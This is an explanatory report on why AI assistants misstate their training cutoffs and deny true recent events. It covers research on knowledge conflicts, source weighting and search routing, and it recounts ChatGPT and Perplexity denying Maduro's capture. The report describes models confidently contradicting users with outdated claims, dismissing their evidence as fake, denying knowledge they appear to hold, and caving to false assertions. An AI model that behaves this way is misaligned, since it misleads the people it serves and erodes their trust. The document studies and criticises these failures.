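Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Of the 23 models with a published date, 17 gave an earlier month than their developer did and six gave the same month. Both GPT-OSS models gave September 2021, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of its two answers. That is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, whose replies people copied all over the web. The newer models may have learned from those copies that September 2021 is the usual chatbot answer to a question about its cutoff.

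A model may also have information from after its stated cutoff and deny it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the researchers asked again with a system prompt that gave the cutoff as November 2023, GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

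The researchers do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o had seen news from November. The press was already discussing a possible visit in October, and the model could have guessed the date. Either way, the weights were the same in both conversations, and one sentence about the cutoff changed a denial into a correct answer. A sharp drop in the LLMLagBench results may therefore show where a model has learned to stop answering rather than where its knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues tracked refusals for this reason.

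The effect of that one sentence helps in interpreting a dispute among OpenAI's customers. In May 2026, a user asked GPT-5.5 for its training cutoff and got June 2024, seventeen months before the 1 December 2025 date in OpenAI's documentation. The user reported this on OpenAI's developer forum in *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026) and suspected that the company was secretly substituting an older model. Without web search, GPT-5.5 had also named GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it knew of. When another user asked for news of the war in Ukraine, the model's account of it ended in June 2024.

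In *Stealth Model Swap?*, someone who signed as Mark G., apparently on OpenAI's behalf, acknowledged that GPT-5.5 might report June 2024 as its cutoff despite the documentation. He listed three possible causes: the model gave an outdated answer about itself, requests were routed to another model, or the documentation or interface was inconsistent. Users only inferred that the model had been secretly swapped. Their further tests do little to support this, because a current model would also report no news after June 2024 if its instructions gave that date as its cutoff. A better test would state the documented cutoff in the prompt and then ask about events from 2025.

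Some evidence suggests that a system prompt is to blame. In another thread on the forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4's answer gave the same date, attributed it to the system prompt and did not vouch for anything later. A reply confirmed the behaviour, cited a documented cutoff of 31 August 2025 and promised to raise the matter with OpenAI's team, but said only that the prompt might be influencing the model. The evidence for what the prompt contains is the model's own description of it. Another participant had obtained news up to June 2025 from GPT-5.4 without a search, so the model's knowledge evidently extended well past the date it gave.

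OpenAI has added such a sentence before. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a post in the company's name confirmed that OpenAI appended a knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message. According to the post, the model otherwise did not know where its knowledge ended and made more mistakes about the previous year's events. If OpenAI carried an old date over into later models' prompts, that would explain the reports about GPT-5.4 and perhaps those about GPT-5.5, but this is a guess.

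When a model places its cutoff too early, the harm depends on whether it also has today's date. When the thread about GPT-5.5 began, on 28 May 2026, the model's knowledge was about six months old by OpenAI's documentation and 23 months old by the cutoff the model stated. A model that has the date and overestimates the age of its knowledge this much will withhold things it knows, but it also has more reason to accept a user's claim about something new. Without the date, placing the cutoff too early can also make the model guess too early a date for the present, so that it treats a true statement about 2025 as a mistake about the future.

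### How long the gap is

The length of the gap also depends on which cutoff one counts from. Anthropic gives a reliable cutoff and a training-data cutoff, which are five months apart for Claude Haiku 4.5. An event from April 2025 falls between the two, so that model's training data may well include some reports of it, but too few to make the model's answers about it reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both cutoffs. Its knowledge of that June is probably still thinner than its knowledge of January, because coverage of recent events builds up slowly on the web.

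When the system prompt gives the date as 1 September 2026, the day of Fable 5.1's release, two months have already passed since the model's training ended at the end of June. Anthropic has promised not to retire the model before 1 September 2027, when the gap will be fourteen months. If people use it evenly over those twelve months and it assumes that the present is the end of its training, it will be wrong about the date by an average of (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 months.

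Even without a date in its context, Fable 5.1 could do better. If it always assumed a gap of eight months, and so guessed the end of February 2027, it would be off by at most six months in that year, and by three on average. With the date in its context, it could work out the gap by subtraction.

Even that result is too low for any subject where the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one. If Fable 5.1's knowledge of a programming library stops six months early, at the end of December 2025, the gap for questions about that library ranges from 8 to 20 months and averages 14.

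## Why an older fact can win over a newer one inside the model

A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data includes the newer fact. If a minister took office a year before the cutoff, the weights may hold both the new minister's name and the predecessor's but give the predecessor's a higher probability. In most wrong corrections, however, the newer fact dates from after training, so the weights hold only the old fact and the new one is in the user's message. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) calls a contradiction within the weights an intra-memory conflict and one between the weights and the context a context-memory conflict.

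Researchers can study conflicts within the weights directly, because they can test whether a model is able to produce the newer fact at all.

### When the weights hold both facts

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this situation parametric temporal conflict. A model has such a conflict about a question if two conditions hold:

- P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)
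- P(new answer | question with a date) ≫ P(old answer | question with a date)

P(answer | text) is the probability the model assigns to an answer following that text. The model assigns a higher probability to the outdated answer when the text has no date, but a much higher probability to the new one when the text includes a date such as "As of 2016". In practice, Hossain and colleagues counted any lead for the new answer, however small.

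They also wanted to exclude cases in which the model had barely learned the new answer. They therefore kept a question only if, with the date added, the new answer's average log-probability per token was at least −3, or a probability of about 5% per token. This filter is lenient, since a three-token name could pass with a total probability of about one in 8,000.

One of their examples is the German company Deutsche Telekom, where Höttges replaced Obermann as chief executive on 1 January 2014. The probabilities below are invented, and each surname counts as one token:

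| Result | Obermann, no date | Höttges, no date | Obermann, "As of 2016" | Höttges, "As of 2016" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| No conflict: the old name wins either way | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Excluded: the new name is too improbable | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The real data consists of 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They cover heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. Each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days, which gave the old name time to spread. Hossain and colleagues checked the records with a program and have not yet finished a manual audit of 200 of them.

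They tested four open base models, meaning models without post-training. Depending on the model, between 28% and 66% of the handovers passed the filter, and 4 to 10% of those were conflicts. The remaining columns show how often each intervention made the new holder more probable than the old one in these conflict cases:

| Model | Conflicts among questions kept | Date before the question | Activation patching | Steering | Random direction |
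|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78.2% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 8.5% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

Conflicts explain only a small part of the models' outdated preferences. Llama favoured the old holder for about 4,700 of the 8,746 handovers, but only 596 of these met the definition of a conflict and passed the filter. In the rest, the new name was too improbable or the date didn't change the preference.

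Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases because they responded to a date, so the date's success is less impressive than it looks. They selected the cases with the wording "As of 2016, who was..." and, for the test in the table, used "In 2016:" followed by the original question. The effect therefore usually survives a change of wording, though it did not in 19 to 39% of cases. Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15 to 42% of cases.

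A date can also make the answer worse. The published totals imply that it changed the answer from the new holder to the old one in between 1.6 and 2.8% of all handovers. For the smallest model, the answer changed to the new holder in 2.4% of handovers and to the old one in 1.9%, so in some conflicts the two answers may be almost equally likely, and any change of wording could switch them.

### What the interventions show

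A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the question with the date and saved the last token's activations at one layer. They then ran the question without the date, replacing the last token's activations at that layer with the saved ones. At the most effective layer, this flipped the preference in 72 to 85% of cases. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers.

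This suggests that the date affects the choice between the two names late in the computation. But in Llama, copying activations worked best at the last layer, where they already largely determine the next token. Copying them there is close to copying the answer from the run with the date, so a high success rate at that layer is little help in explaining why the old name was winning.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, also found that competing answers emerge in the last few layers. They trained models on contradictory biographies of fictional people, then copied in activations from versions trained without the contradictions. This changed 21 to 67% of the answers about fictional people, but only 14 to 43% when they repeated the experiment with real-world facts. Results from invented biographies may therefore overstate how easily such conflicts can be fixed.

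In the steering experiment, Hossain and colleagues calculated the average change in activations that a date causes and added a multiple of it to the run without a date. This flipped 29 to 62% of the conflict cases, while a random change of the same size flipped 18 to 31%. The difference is large for the two Qwen models but only five percentage points for Mistral and seven for Llama. Because random changes worked so often, many of the old names were probably only slightly ahead.

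None of this is a practical remedy, because nobody can yet reliably tell which questions involve a conflict. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' activations and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random question with a conflict above a random question without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on questions about places and organisations that it had not seen in training.

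The experiments also compare only two names, whereas a model writing freely can give any answer. When the models wrote their own answers to conflict questions with the date added, they gave the new holder's name only 1 to 15% of the time. Many replies named nobody, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models often continue a question in odd ways, so they are a poor guide to how an assistant would answer. Hossain and colleagues left out models with assistant training because that training would have made it harder to measure what the weights contain. Their models are also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the rates come from a list of handovers rather than from users' questions.

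### Whether repetition favours older facts

Models may have these preferences because older facts appear more often in their training data. Obermann ran Deutsche Telekom for about seven years. If a model's training data ended a few months after he left, it would contain seven years of articles naming him as chief executive and a few months of articles naming Höttges. Hossain and colleagues tested this hypothesis only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, which also differ in their training data and cutoffs.

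One of their results does fit it. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. After an earlier handover, the new holder has had years of coverage, and after a later one, the new name may be missing from the training data.

Studies of OLMo, a family of open models with public training data, support parts of the hypothesis. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the model recalls a fact more reliably the more often it occurs in that data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that the earliest of the medical reviews it examined had the most mentions in the data, having had the longest time to spread across the web. Together, these results make it likely that an old answer can beat a new one because of repetition, though neither shows this happening.

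*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It describes an experiment that gave models extra training on sentences about 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how often each fact appeared. More exposure shifted the models' preference between the two people in each pair in all nine training runs, but the average effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama. Neither person's facts were newer, so the experiment supports the role of repetition but doesn't test the role of age.

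Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and that when a fact first appears in training may also matter. Style may matter too. According to Pham and colleagues, earlier research found that models given conflicting information favour the version in formal, well-spelled text. A long official biography of a former minister might therefore outweigh several hasty posts about the successor.

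Base models often give outdated answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked some to name the most recent instance of various recurring events, and the models gave the current answer for 4% of the prompts and a real but older one for 81%. The test did not establish whether the newer answers were in the weights, so we can't tell from it how often a model had learned the newer answer but still gave an older one.

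### How changeable facts respond to new context

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that a model accepts another answer to a question less easily if its training data contains several past answers. They asked three small chat models questions with and without a Wikipedia passage containing an answer. In half of the passages, they had replaced the correct answer with a similar but wrong one. They counted a model as persuaded if its answer changed to match the passage, and as stubborn if it kept an answer that contradicted the passage.

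| Model | Persuaded, stable facts | Persuaded, changing facts | Stubborn, stable facts | Stubborn, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

Marjanović and colleagues concluded that supplying documents may work least well for the facts that change most often, which most need updating. But they identified changing facts by the number of edits to a Wikidata entry, and an editor may have been correcting a mistake. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1,369 of the 2,495 supposedly changing facts had an edit count of only two. Some of the questions were about who directed a film, which rarely changes after release.

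Dey and colleagues reproduced the DynamicQA result, but they also reproduced the opposite result on MuLan, a test that selects facts by type. In MuLan, context changed the answer for 52 to 72% of changeable facts and 30 to 60% of facts with a single permanent answer. When they tested three sizes of the newer Gemma 3 model on MuLan, changeable facts were easier to update only in the middle size. They regard the question as open. MuLan's prompts also begin with "Imagine that", and a model may complete an imaginary statement more readily than it would accept the same statement as news.

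The small chat models tested in DynamicQA kept an answer that contradicted the passage in fewer than 10% of cases, so having old knowledge does not by itself make a model reject new information. This holds even if the paper's comparison between types of fact is uninformative.

### From missing knowledge to denial

Outdated knowledge about Obermann leads the model to correct a user wrongly only if the model also assumes that what was true at the end of training is still true. When a user mentions a new product, the model may have no older fact to contradict it. In that case, the model denies that the product exists only if it takes having no record of the product to mean that there is no such product.

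This inference can be reasonable. If a user claims that a prime minister resigned two years before the cutoff and the model has no trace of it, the claim is probably false, because the resignation would have left thousands of pages behind. The strength of the inference depends on how likely the training data was to miss the event. Suppose p is the probability that the event happened, before taking the missing record into account, and m is the probability that the training data would contain no record of it if it had happened. Then:

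P(it happened | no record) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The values of m in these examples are invented, and p is 0.5. For the resignation, m might be 0.01, and the probability that it happened falls to about 1%. For a smaller event in the last month before the cutoff, m might be 0.5, and the probability falls only to 33%. For anything after the cutoff, m is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, so the missing record is no evidence. A model that denies such an event is in effect using the value of m that suits the resignation.

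A model that treats the end of its training as the present will make this mistake about every later event. Having the correct date should help, but it isn't enough. Bing's chatbot gave the correct date and still denied that *Avatar* was out.

Some evidence suggests that models represent unfamiliar information differently from information they were trained on. For *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained a model on six datasets in succession and found that its activations reflected how recently it had trained on each one. Activations for data it had never seen lay at the opposite end of the range from those for the most recent data. If assistants have a similar signal, it could help them recognise that they know nothing about a product. But the signal would presumably be the same for a product released last month and one the user had made up, so it could not justify denying that the product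 exists.

### Whether post-training contributes

Post-training probably affects how a model handles the limits of its knowledge. The base models that van Adrichem and colleagues asked about recurring events never declined to answer, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash, a post-trained assistant, declined nearly all of LLMLagBench's questions about the latest events. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and questions differed, but assistants appear to learn to say "I don't know" mostly during post-training.

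It is a conjecture that post-training also teaches them to deny new facts. Developers want assistants to challenge false premises, and the easiest way to write a training example is to invent a product or an event. They cannot write one about a real product that nobody has announced yet. Suppose 950 of 1,000 unfamiliar names in the training examples are inventions. A model that learns to deny anything unfamiliar will be right 95% of the time. A year after release, perhaps 900 of 1,000 unfamiliar names that users mention belong to real things, and the same habit is wrong 90% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

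Training against flattery could have a similar effect. Developers don't want an assistant to abandon a correct answer just because a user objects. If the objecting user is wrong in nearly all the training examples, the model may learn to hold its position whenever a user contradicts what it has learned. It may then also reject a correction from a user who has read this morning's news.

This may not be the main cause. Old training data is enough to explain Bing's first reply about *Avatar*. GPT-5 accepted most of the false details in Suzgun and colleagues' test, so its post-training evidently hadn't produced a general habit of denial. Post-training on people's preferences may even reward agreement, which would lead models to accept false claims instead. The experiments on conflicts within the weights can't settle the question, because they used models that had no post-training.

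A developer could test the conjecture by post-training two copies of the same base model. The first would get the usual false premises, and the second would also get true statements about events from the months after the main training text ended. The developer would then give both copies true and false claims about even later events. If the conjecture is right, the second copy should deny fewer of the true claims. Its responses to the false claims would show whether it had learned to distinguish true claims from false ones or just to agree more often.

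## How models weigh a user's word against documents and their own memory

When a user mentions something new, an assistant can draw on its trained knowledge, the user's statement and sometimes a document. Most experiments have tested trained knowledge against only one of the other two. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three together in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

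The researchers used 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and 1,319 school arithmetic problems, and put each question to the models in thirteen versions. One version was the bare question. Four added a sentence, from either a user or a document, that gave a right or a wrong answer. The other eight added one sentence from each source, in either order. The models had to reply with only the letter of an answer.

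### Keeping right answers and adopting right corrections

Let r₀ be the model's answer to the bare question, a the answer that someone then asserts, r the model's answer after reading the assertion, and t the true answer. Li and colleagues' two main measures are:

- PAR⁺ = P(r = t | r₀ = t, a ≠ t)
- SDR⁺ = P(r = t | r₀ ≠ t, a = t)

PAR⁺ is how often a model keeps a right answer when given a wrong assertion, so a low score corresponds to wrong acceptances. SDR⁺ is how often a model with a wrong answer adopts a right assertion, and a low score is the closest this test comes to measuring wrong corrections. A model that accepted every assertion would score 0 on PAR⁺ and 1 on SDR⁺, and one that rejected every assertion would score the reverse.

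Mean SDR⁺ was between 0.78 and 0.90, depending on the question type and the source of the assertion, while mean PAR⁺ was only 0.31 to 0.41. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if its SDR⁺ is at least 0.5 and its PAR⁺ is below 0.5. Between 67% and 96% of the models met that definition.

### The same answer from a user and from a document

One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the right answer is a bank. The user's version adds the sentence "The answer is bank, I assume," and the document's version adds "The answer is bank, documents say."

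Li and colleagues estimated how much a right assertion from each source multiplies the odds of a right answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). For GPT-4o mini on the everyday questions, a user's assertion multiplied the odds by 12.1 and a document's by 18.4. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of choosing "bank" unaided (an invented figure), which is odds of 0.25:

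- After the user's sentence: 0.25 × 12.1 = 3.0, or a 75% chance
- After the document's sentence: 0.25 × 18.4 = 4.6, or an 82% chance

The ratio of the two multipliers, 12.1 / 18.4 = 0.66, shows how much weight a user's word gets relative to a document's. The ratio was below 1, favouring documents, in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question type. It averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. Post-training shifted weight towards documents. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so those models had on average favoured users before post-training. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

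Some of this difference may come from the users' hesitant wording. On the everyday questions, the users "assume", "reckon" or "suppose", while the documents "state" or "indicate". But the ratio for these short sentences was almost the same on the arithmetic problems (0.84, against 0.85), where the users "calculate" or "determine", so hesitant wording is probably not the whole explanation.

The preference for documents nearly disappeared when the assertion was a fuller sentence about revolving doors and banks, ending in "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings". The ratio rose to 0.97 on the everyday questions and 0.99 on arithmetic. People usually tell an assistant about an event in sentences like these, so the label may matter less in ordinary use than readers might infer from the headline figure.

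Models also gave more weight to the last assertion before the question. On the everyday questions, moving the document from first to last raised its median share of the total influence from 22% to 36%.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared kinds of sources by giving 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and products, with each table attributed to an invented source. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users, but repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The models had no knowledge of these fictional subjects, so the experiment does not show whether a newspaper's name would overcome an outdated belief. If it would, a user could do better by pasting an article than by describing it.

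### Training models to resist wrong assertions

Li and colleagues also tried to make two small models less easily swayed. They trained one copy of each on bare questions ("plain" below) and another on a mixture in which 70% of the questions came with right, wrong or conflicting assertions.

| Model | PAR⁺ | SDR⁺ | Accuracy when assertions are right | Accuracy when assertions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
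| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.18 | 0.92 | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 0.31 | 0.88 | 96.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 0.67 | 0.65 | 89.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.25 | 0.86 | 93.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 0.38 | 0.79 | 90.4% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 0.59 | 0.65 | 85.8% | 44.3% |

Li and colleagues present the mixed training as a success because both rates end up above 0.5, but it raised the chance that Qwen fails to adopt a user's true correction from 8% to 35%. The difficulty of the questions Qwen still got wrong after training explains little of this rise, because plain training improved its accuracy on bare questions slightly more than mixed training did and left SDR⁺ at 0.88.

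With mixed training, Qwen improved by 41 percentage points when the assertions were wrong and declined by 7 when they were right, so the training helps overall only if fewer than about 85% of assertions are right (41 / 48). For Llama, the threshold is about 78%. If 90% of users' statements about recent events are true, as in the hypothetical used earlier, both original models would do better than the retrained ones.

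A system prompt telling Qwen3-8B to use only its own knowledge also increased its resistance in step-by-step reasoning mode, raising PAR⁺ from 0.45 to 0.57. Li and colleagues report that the model became no less willing to adopt right answers. The instruction makes sense for arithmetic, which a model can work out for itself, but it would be a bad one for news from after the cutoff.

### Why deployed assistants deny true news

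These models too readily accept what they are told, and so did GPT-5 when Suzgun and colleagues gave it questions with false details. But Perplexity denied that Chuck Norris had died even after a user supplied several news reports and the family's statement.

Part of the contradiction is only apparent, because a model can be very credulous and still make many wrong corrections. Li and colleagues report a mean SDR⁺ of 0.87 for users' assertions and a mean PAR⁺ of 0.41. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 users report true facts that contradict a model's knowledge and 100 report false ones. At those rates, the model would fail to adopt 130 of the true facts and would give up its right answer in 59 of the false cases, so it would make over twice as many errors through scepticism as through credulity. The sceptical errors are also more visible, since mistaken users see no reason to complain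 when the model agrees with them.

This arithmetic shows that the two findings are compatible, but its rates come from questions about revolving doors. It also doesn't explain why an assistant would keep denying an event after seeing good evidence.

### Questions that do not change with time

The answers to Li and colleagues' questions do not depend on the date, so their test did not cover cases where a model's knowledge might be out of date. It would have missed any tendency to resist new information specifically about facts that change. The evidence for this tendency is mixed, since DynamicQA and MuLan reported conflicting results.

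*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included 238 questions drawn from news articles of March 2024, five months after GPT-4o's stated cutoff. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. The other five models reached between 91% and 97% with the article. Models evidently don't reject a document just because it is new. However, the answers were figures, such as the points a basketball player scored in a final, and a model rarely has a reason to dispute those.

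In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) took questions to which a model's answer from memory was outdated or mistaken, and gave the model a genuine passage containing the right answer. Three open models repeated their mistake in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

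Models were more likely to repeat a wrong answer from memory if the passage also mentioned that answer. For example, one passage said that Coldplay had headlined the Super Bowl halftime show, with Beyoncé as a guest. The question was who the main performer had been, and the wrong answer from memory was Beyoncé. Across the question sets, having the wrong answer in the passage raised the failure rate by 1 to 11 percentage points. News about a change in office usually names the previous officeholder too, so an article about Friedrich Merz becoming chancellor is likely to mention Olaf Scholz.

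Even so, the failure rates are low, and more realistic material seems to lower them further. Augenstein reports that models reject what is in their context less often when tested on real claims and web evidence than on artificial data. The unchanging questions therefore can't explain much of the difference between test results and real use.

### Older and smaller models

The models Li and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might be more stubborn. But Bing's chatbot was already denying true statements in February 2023, and recent models still give in to false ones. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly when they were worded in two ways. A simulated user then contradicted the model, insisted and finally appealed to an authority. Eight small models adopted the user's false answer in 52 to 96% of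 cases.

A model's size may matter more than its age. The three Qwen 3.5 models in that experiment gave in 90%, 83% and 55% of the time, and the largest gave in least often. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a similar pattern in 31 models. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer, Warsaw in this case, more often (rank correlation 0.53). Post-training had no consistent effect. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 in the standard assistant version of Ministral-3.

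Deployed assistants are probably larger than most of the models in these experiments, so they may rely more on memory. But the statements that Dutta's and Fouilhé's teams supplied were all false, so resisting them was correct. Neither experiment shows that a larger model would also resist a true statement about an event after its cutoff.

### Claims far from what a model expects

ClashEval provides the best evidence for another explanation. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in documents by varying amounts and recorded when a model followed the altered text. Asked when a congressman became chairman of a committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 (the right year was 1976). It switched to 1965 when a document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053. It also accepted a nearby real city as a man's birthplace when a document named one, but not the invented "Simpsonsopolis".

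The models followed documents less often the further the altered answer was from the original. They also did so less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For each ten-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its answer, its use of the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points. Still, GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 61% of the cases where its own answer had been right, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 31%.

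An assassination or the capture of a president is also far from anything a model would predict, which would explain why the best-known denials concern dramatic events. It would also help to explain the low resistance in the three-source test. When a model knew the right answer, Li and colleagues had the user or document assert the wrong option that the model considered most probable, whereas a user with startling news asserts something the model considers improbable.

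Surprise is only a partial explanation, because models sometimes accept absurd claims. The 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested answered with the memorised capital only 30% of the time on average, although many of them are small or have had no post-training. Surprise also doesn't explain why an assistant would deny something as unsurprising as version 8 of a program following version 7. And because the altered documents in ClashEval were false, the experiment couldn't show whether models are less likely to accept a *true* claim the more surprising it is.

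### Prompts that tell the model to use the text

The prompts used in these experiments may explain some of the acceptance. Kortukov and colleagues told their models to extract the answer directly from the passage, and ClashEval's standard prompt included an instruction to use the retrieved text. Both experiments therefore partly measured whether a model could follow such instructions. When Wu and colleagues instead invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it followed the documents less. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model.

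In an ordinary conversation, a user may mention a new minister while asking for help with a letter, and the assistant has no instruction to treat the remark as evidence. The assistant can also object at length, whereas Li and colleagues' models could give only one-letter answers. The most plausible explanation for the contradiction is this difference in format combined with the fact that much true news is surprising, but no experiment has separated the two.

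### The experiment that is missing

The test proposed earlier, in which users mention true and false claims about recent events, could separate the effects of format and surprise if researchers paired each true claim with an equally plausible false one. Suppose a company was choosing between two likely candidates for chief executive when the training data ended. The true claim would name the candidate who got the job, and the false one the other candidate. The researchers could first ask the model how likely each appointment was and keep only the pairs to which it gave similar probabilities. They would repeat this for events ranging from routine software releases to assassinations.

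The claim would come from the user in some conversations and appear word for word in an attached article in others. Without search, a model would have no good way to tell the true claim from its matched false one. The important result would therefore be how often the model denied either claim instead of saying it didn't know, and whether it did so more often when the claim was more surprising or less often when the claim came from an article.

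Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, come closest to this. They had GPT-4o mini play various American adults and rate, from 1 to 7, the believability of 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. The true claims averaged 4.03, almost exactly the midpoint, and the false ones 3.25. When they included only the false claims for which the model reported having no factual basis, the gap shrank to 0.28.

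These ratings suggest uncertainty more than denial, but the model was judging isolated claims in character rather than answering a user who had made them. The true and false claims were also not matched for plausibility. GPT-4o wrote all the false ones, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the model may have responded partly to writing style.

Guo and colleagues also found that teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash about common manipulation techniques, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its rating of false claims. When they added a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false, the same lesson raised the model's belief in the true claims and lowered its belief in the false ones.

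## Searches that are not run and search results that are not believed

An assistant with web search can check a user's claim instead of having to choose between that claim and its trained knowledge. This helps only if the assistant runs the search, finds up-to-date pages and accepts what they report. On 3 January 2026, two widely used products denied one of the biggest news stories of the year while reports of it were widely available online.

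### Wired's test of the Maduro news

American forces attacked Caracas overnight and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and also asked Perplexity, which advertised real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes much of Wired's report.

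ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It added that any claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong.

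The question assumed the capture had happened, so both denials were wrong corrections. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report, describes ChatGPT denying the attack for most of that day. People on AI forums said that when they offered screenshots of the news as proof, the assistant called them fake or attributed them to rumour. By Saturday afternoon, a Slashdot commenter was getting correct answers to Wired's question from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The two accounts are consistent if that was an American afternoon, since it was already evening in Spain.

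### Old data or a missing search

Wired called the denials "expected behavior" for a model with an old cutoff (September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT). The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review. When it put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency in when it searches.

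This is probably right about ChatGPT, but the retest doesn't prove it. By Monday the web had far more about the raid than on Saturday morning, so a search that failed the first time might have worked the second. OpenAI could also have changed ChatGPT in the meantime to search whenever someone mentioned Venezuela. A more convincing test would have been to ask ChatGPT the question fifty times within the same hour and record whether it searched each time.

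Because of its old cutoff, ChatGPT would get the news wrong if it relied on its weights, and it relied on them because it didn't search. Neither fact explains why it denied the news, since it could have said that it didn't know.

Perplexity may have failed differently. Its reference to late 2025 suggests that it had some fairly recent material, perhaps from a search that returned pages written before the raid. A December page naming Maduro as president would have been accurate when written but useless for checking whether the raid had happened. Perplexity's answer also flatly denied that any such invasion had taken place, so Columbia Journalism Review is too generous in calling it technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025.

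### How an assistant decides whether to search

A search costs money and makes the user wait, so most assistants do not run one for every message. Companies don't publish the details, and Columbia Journalism Review thinks they probably change all the time, but the general procedure is this:

1. The software adds the user's message to the context.
2. A router, which may be a separate program or the model itself, estimates whether the answer needs fresh information. It goes by clues such as the wording of the question and the earlier conversation.
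3. If the router decides against a search, the model answers from its weights. Otherwise, the model writes one or more search queries.
4. The search engine returns a list of titles with short extracts and often dates, and the software adds the list to the context.
5. The model opens some of the pages, searches again or writes its answer.

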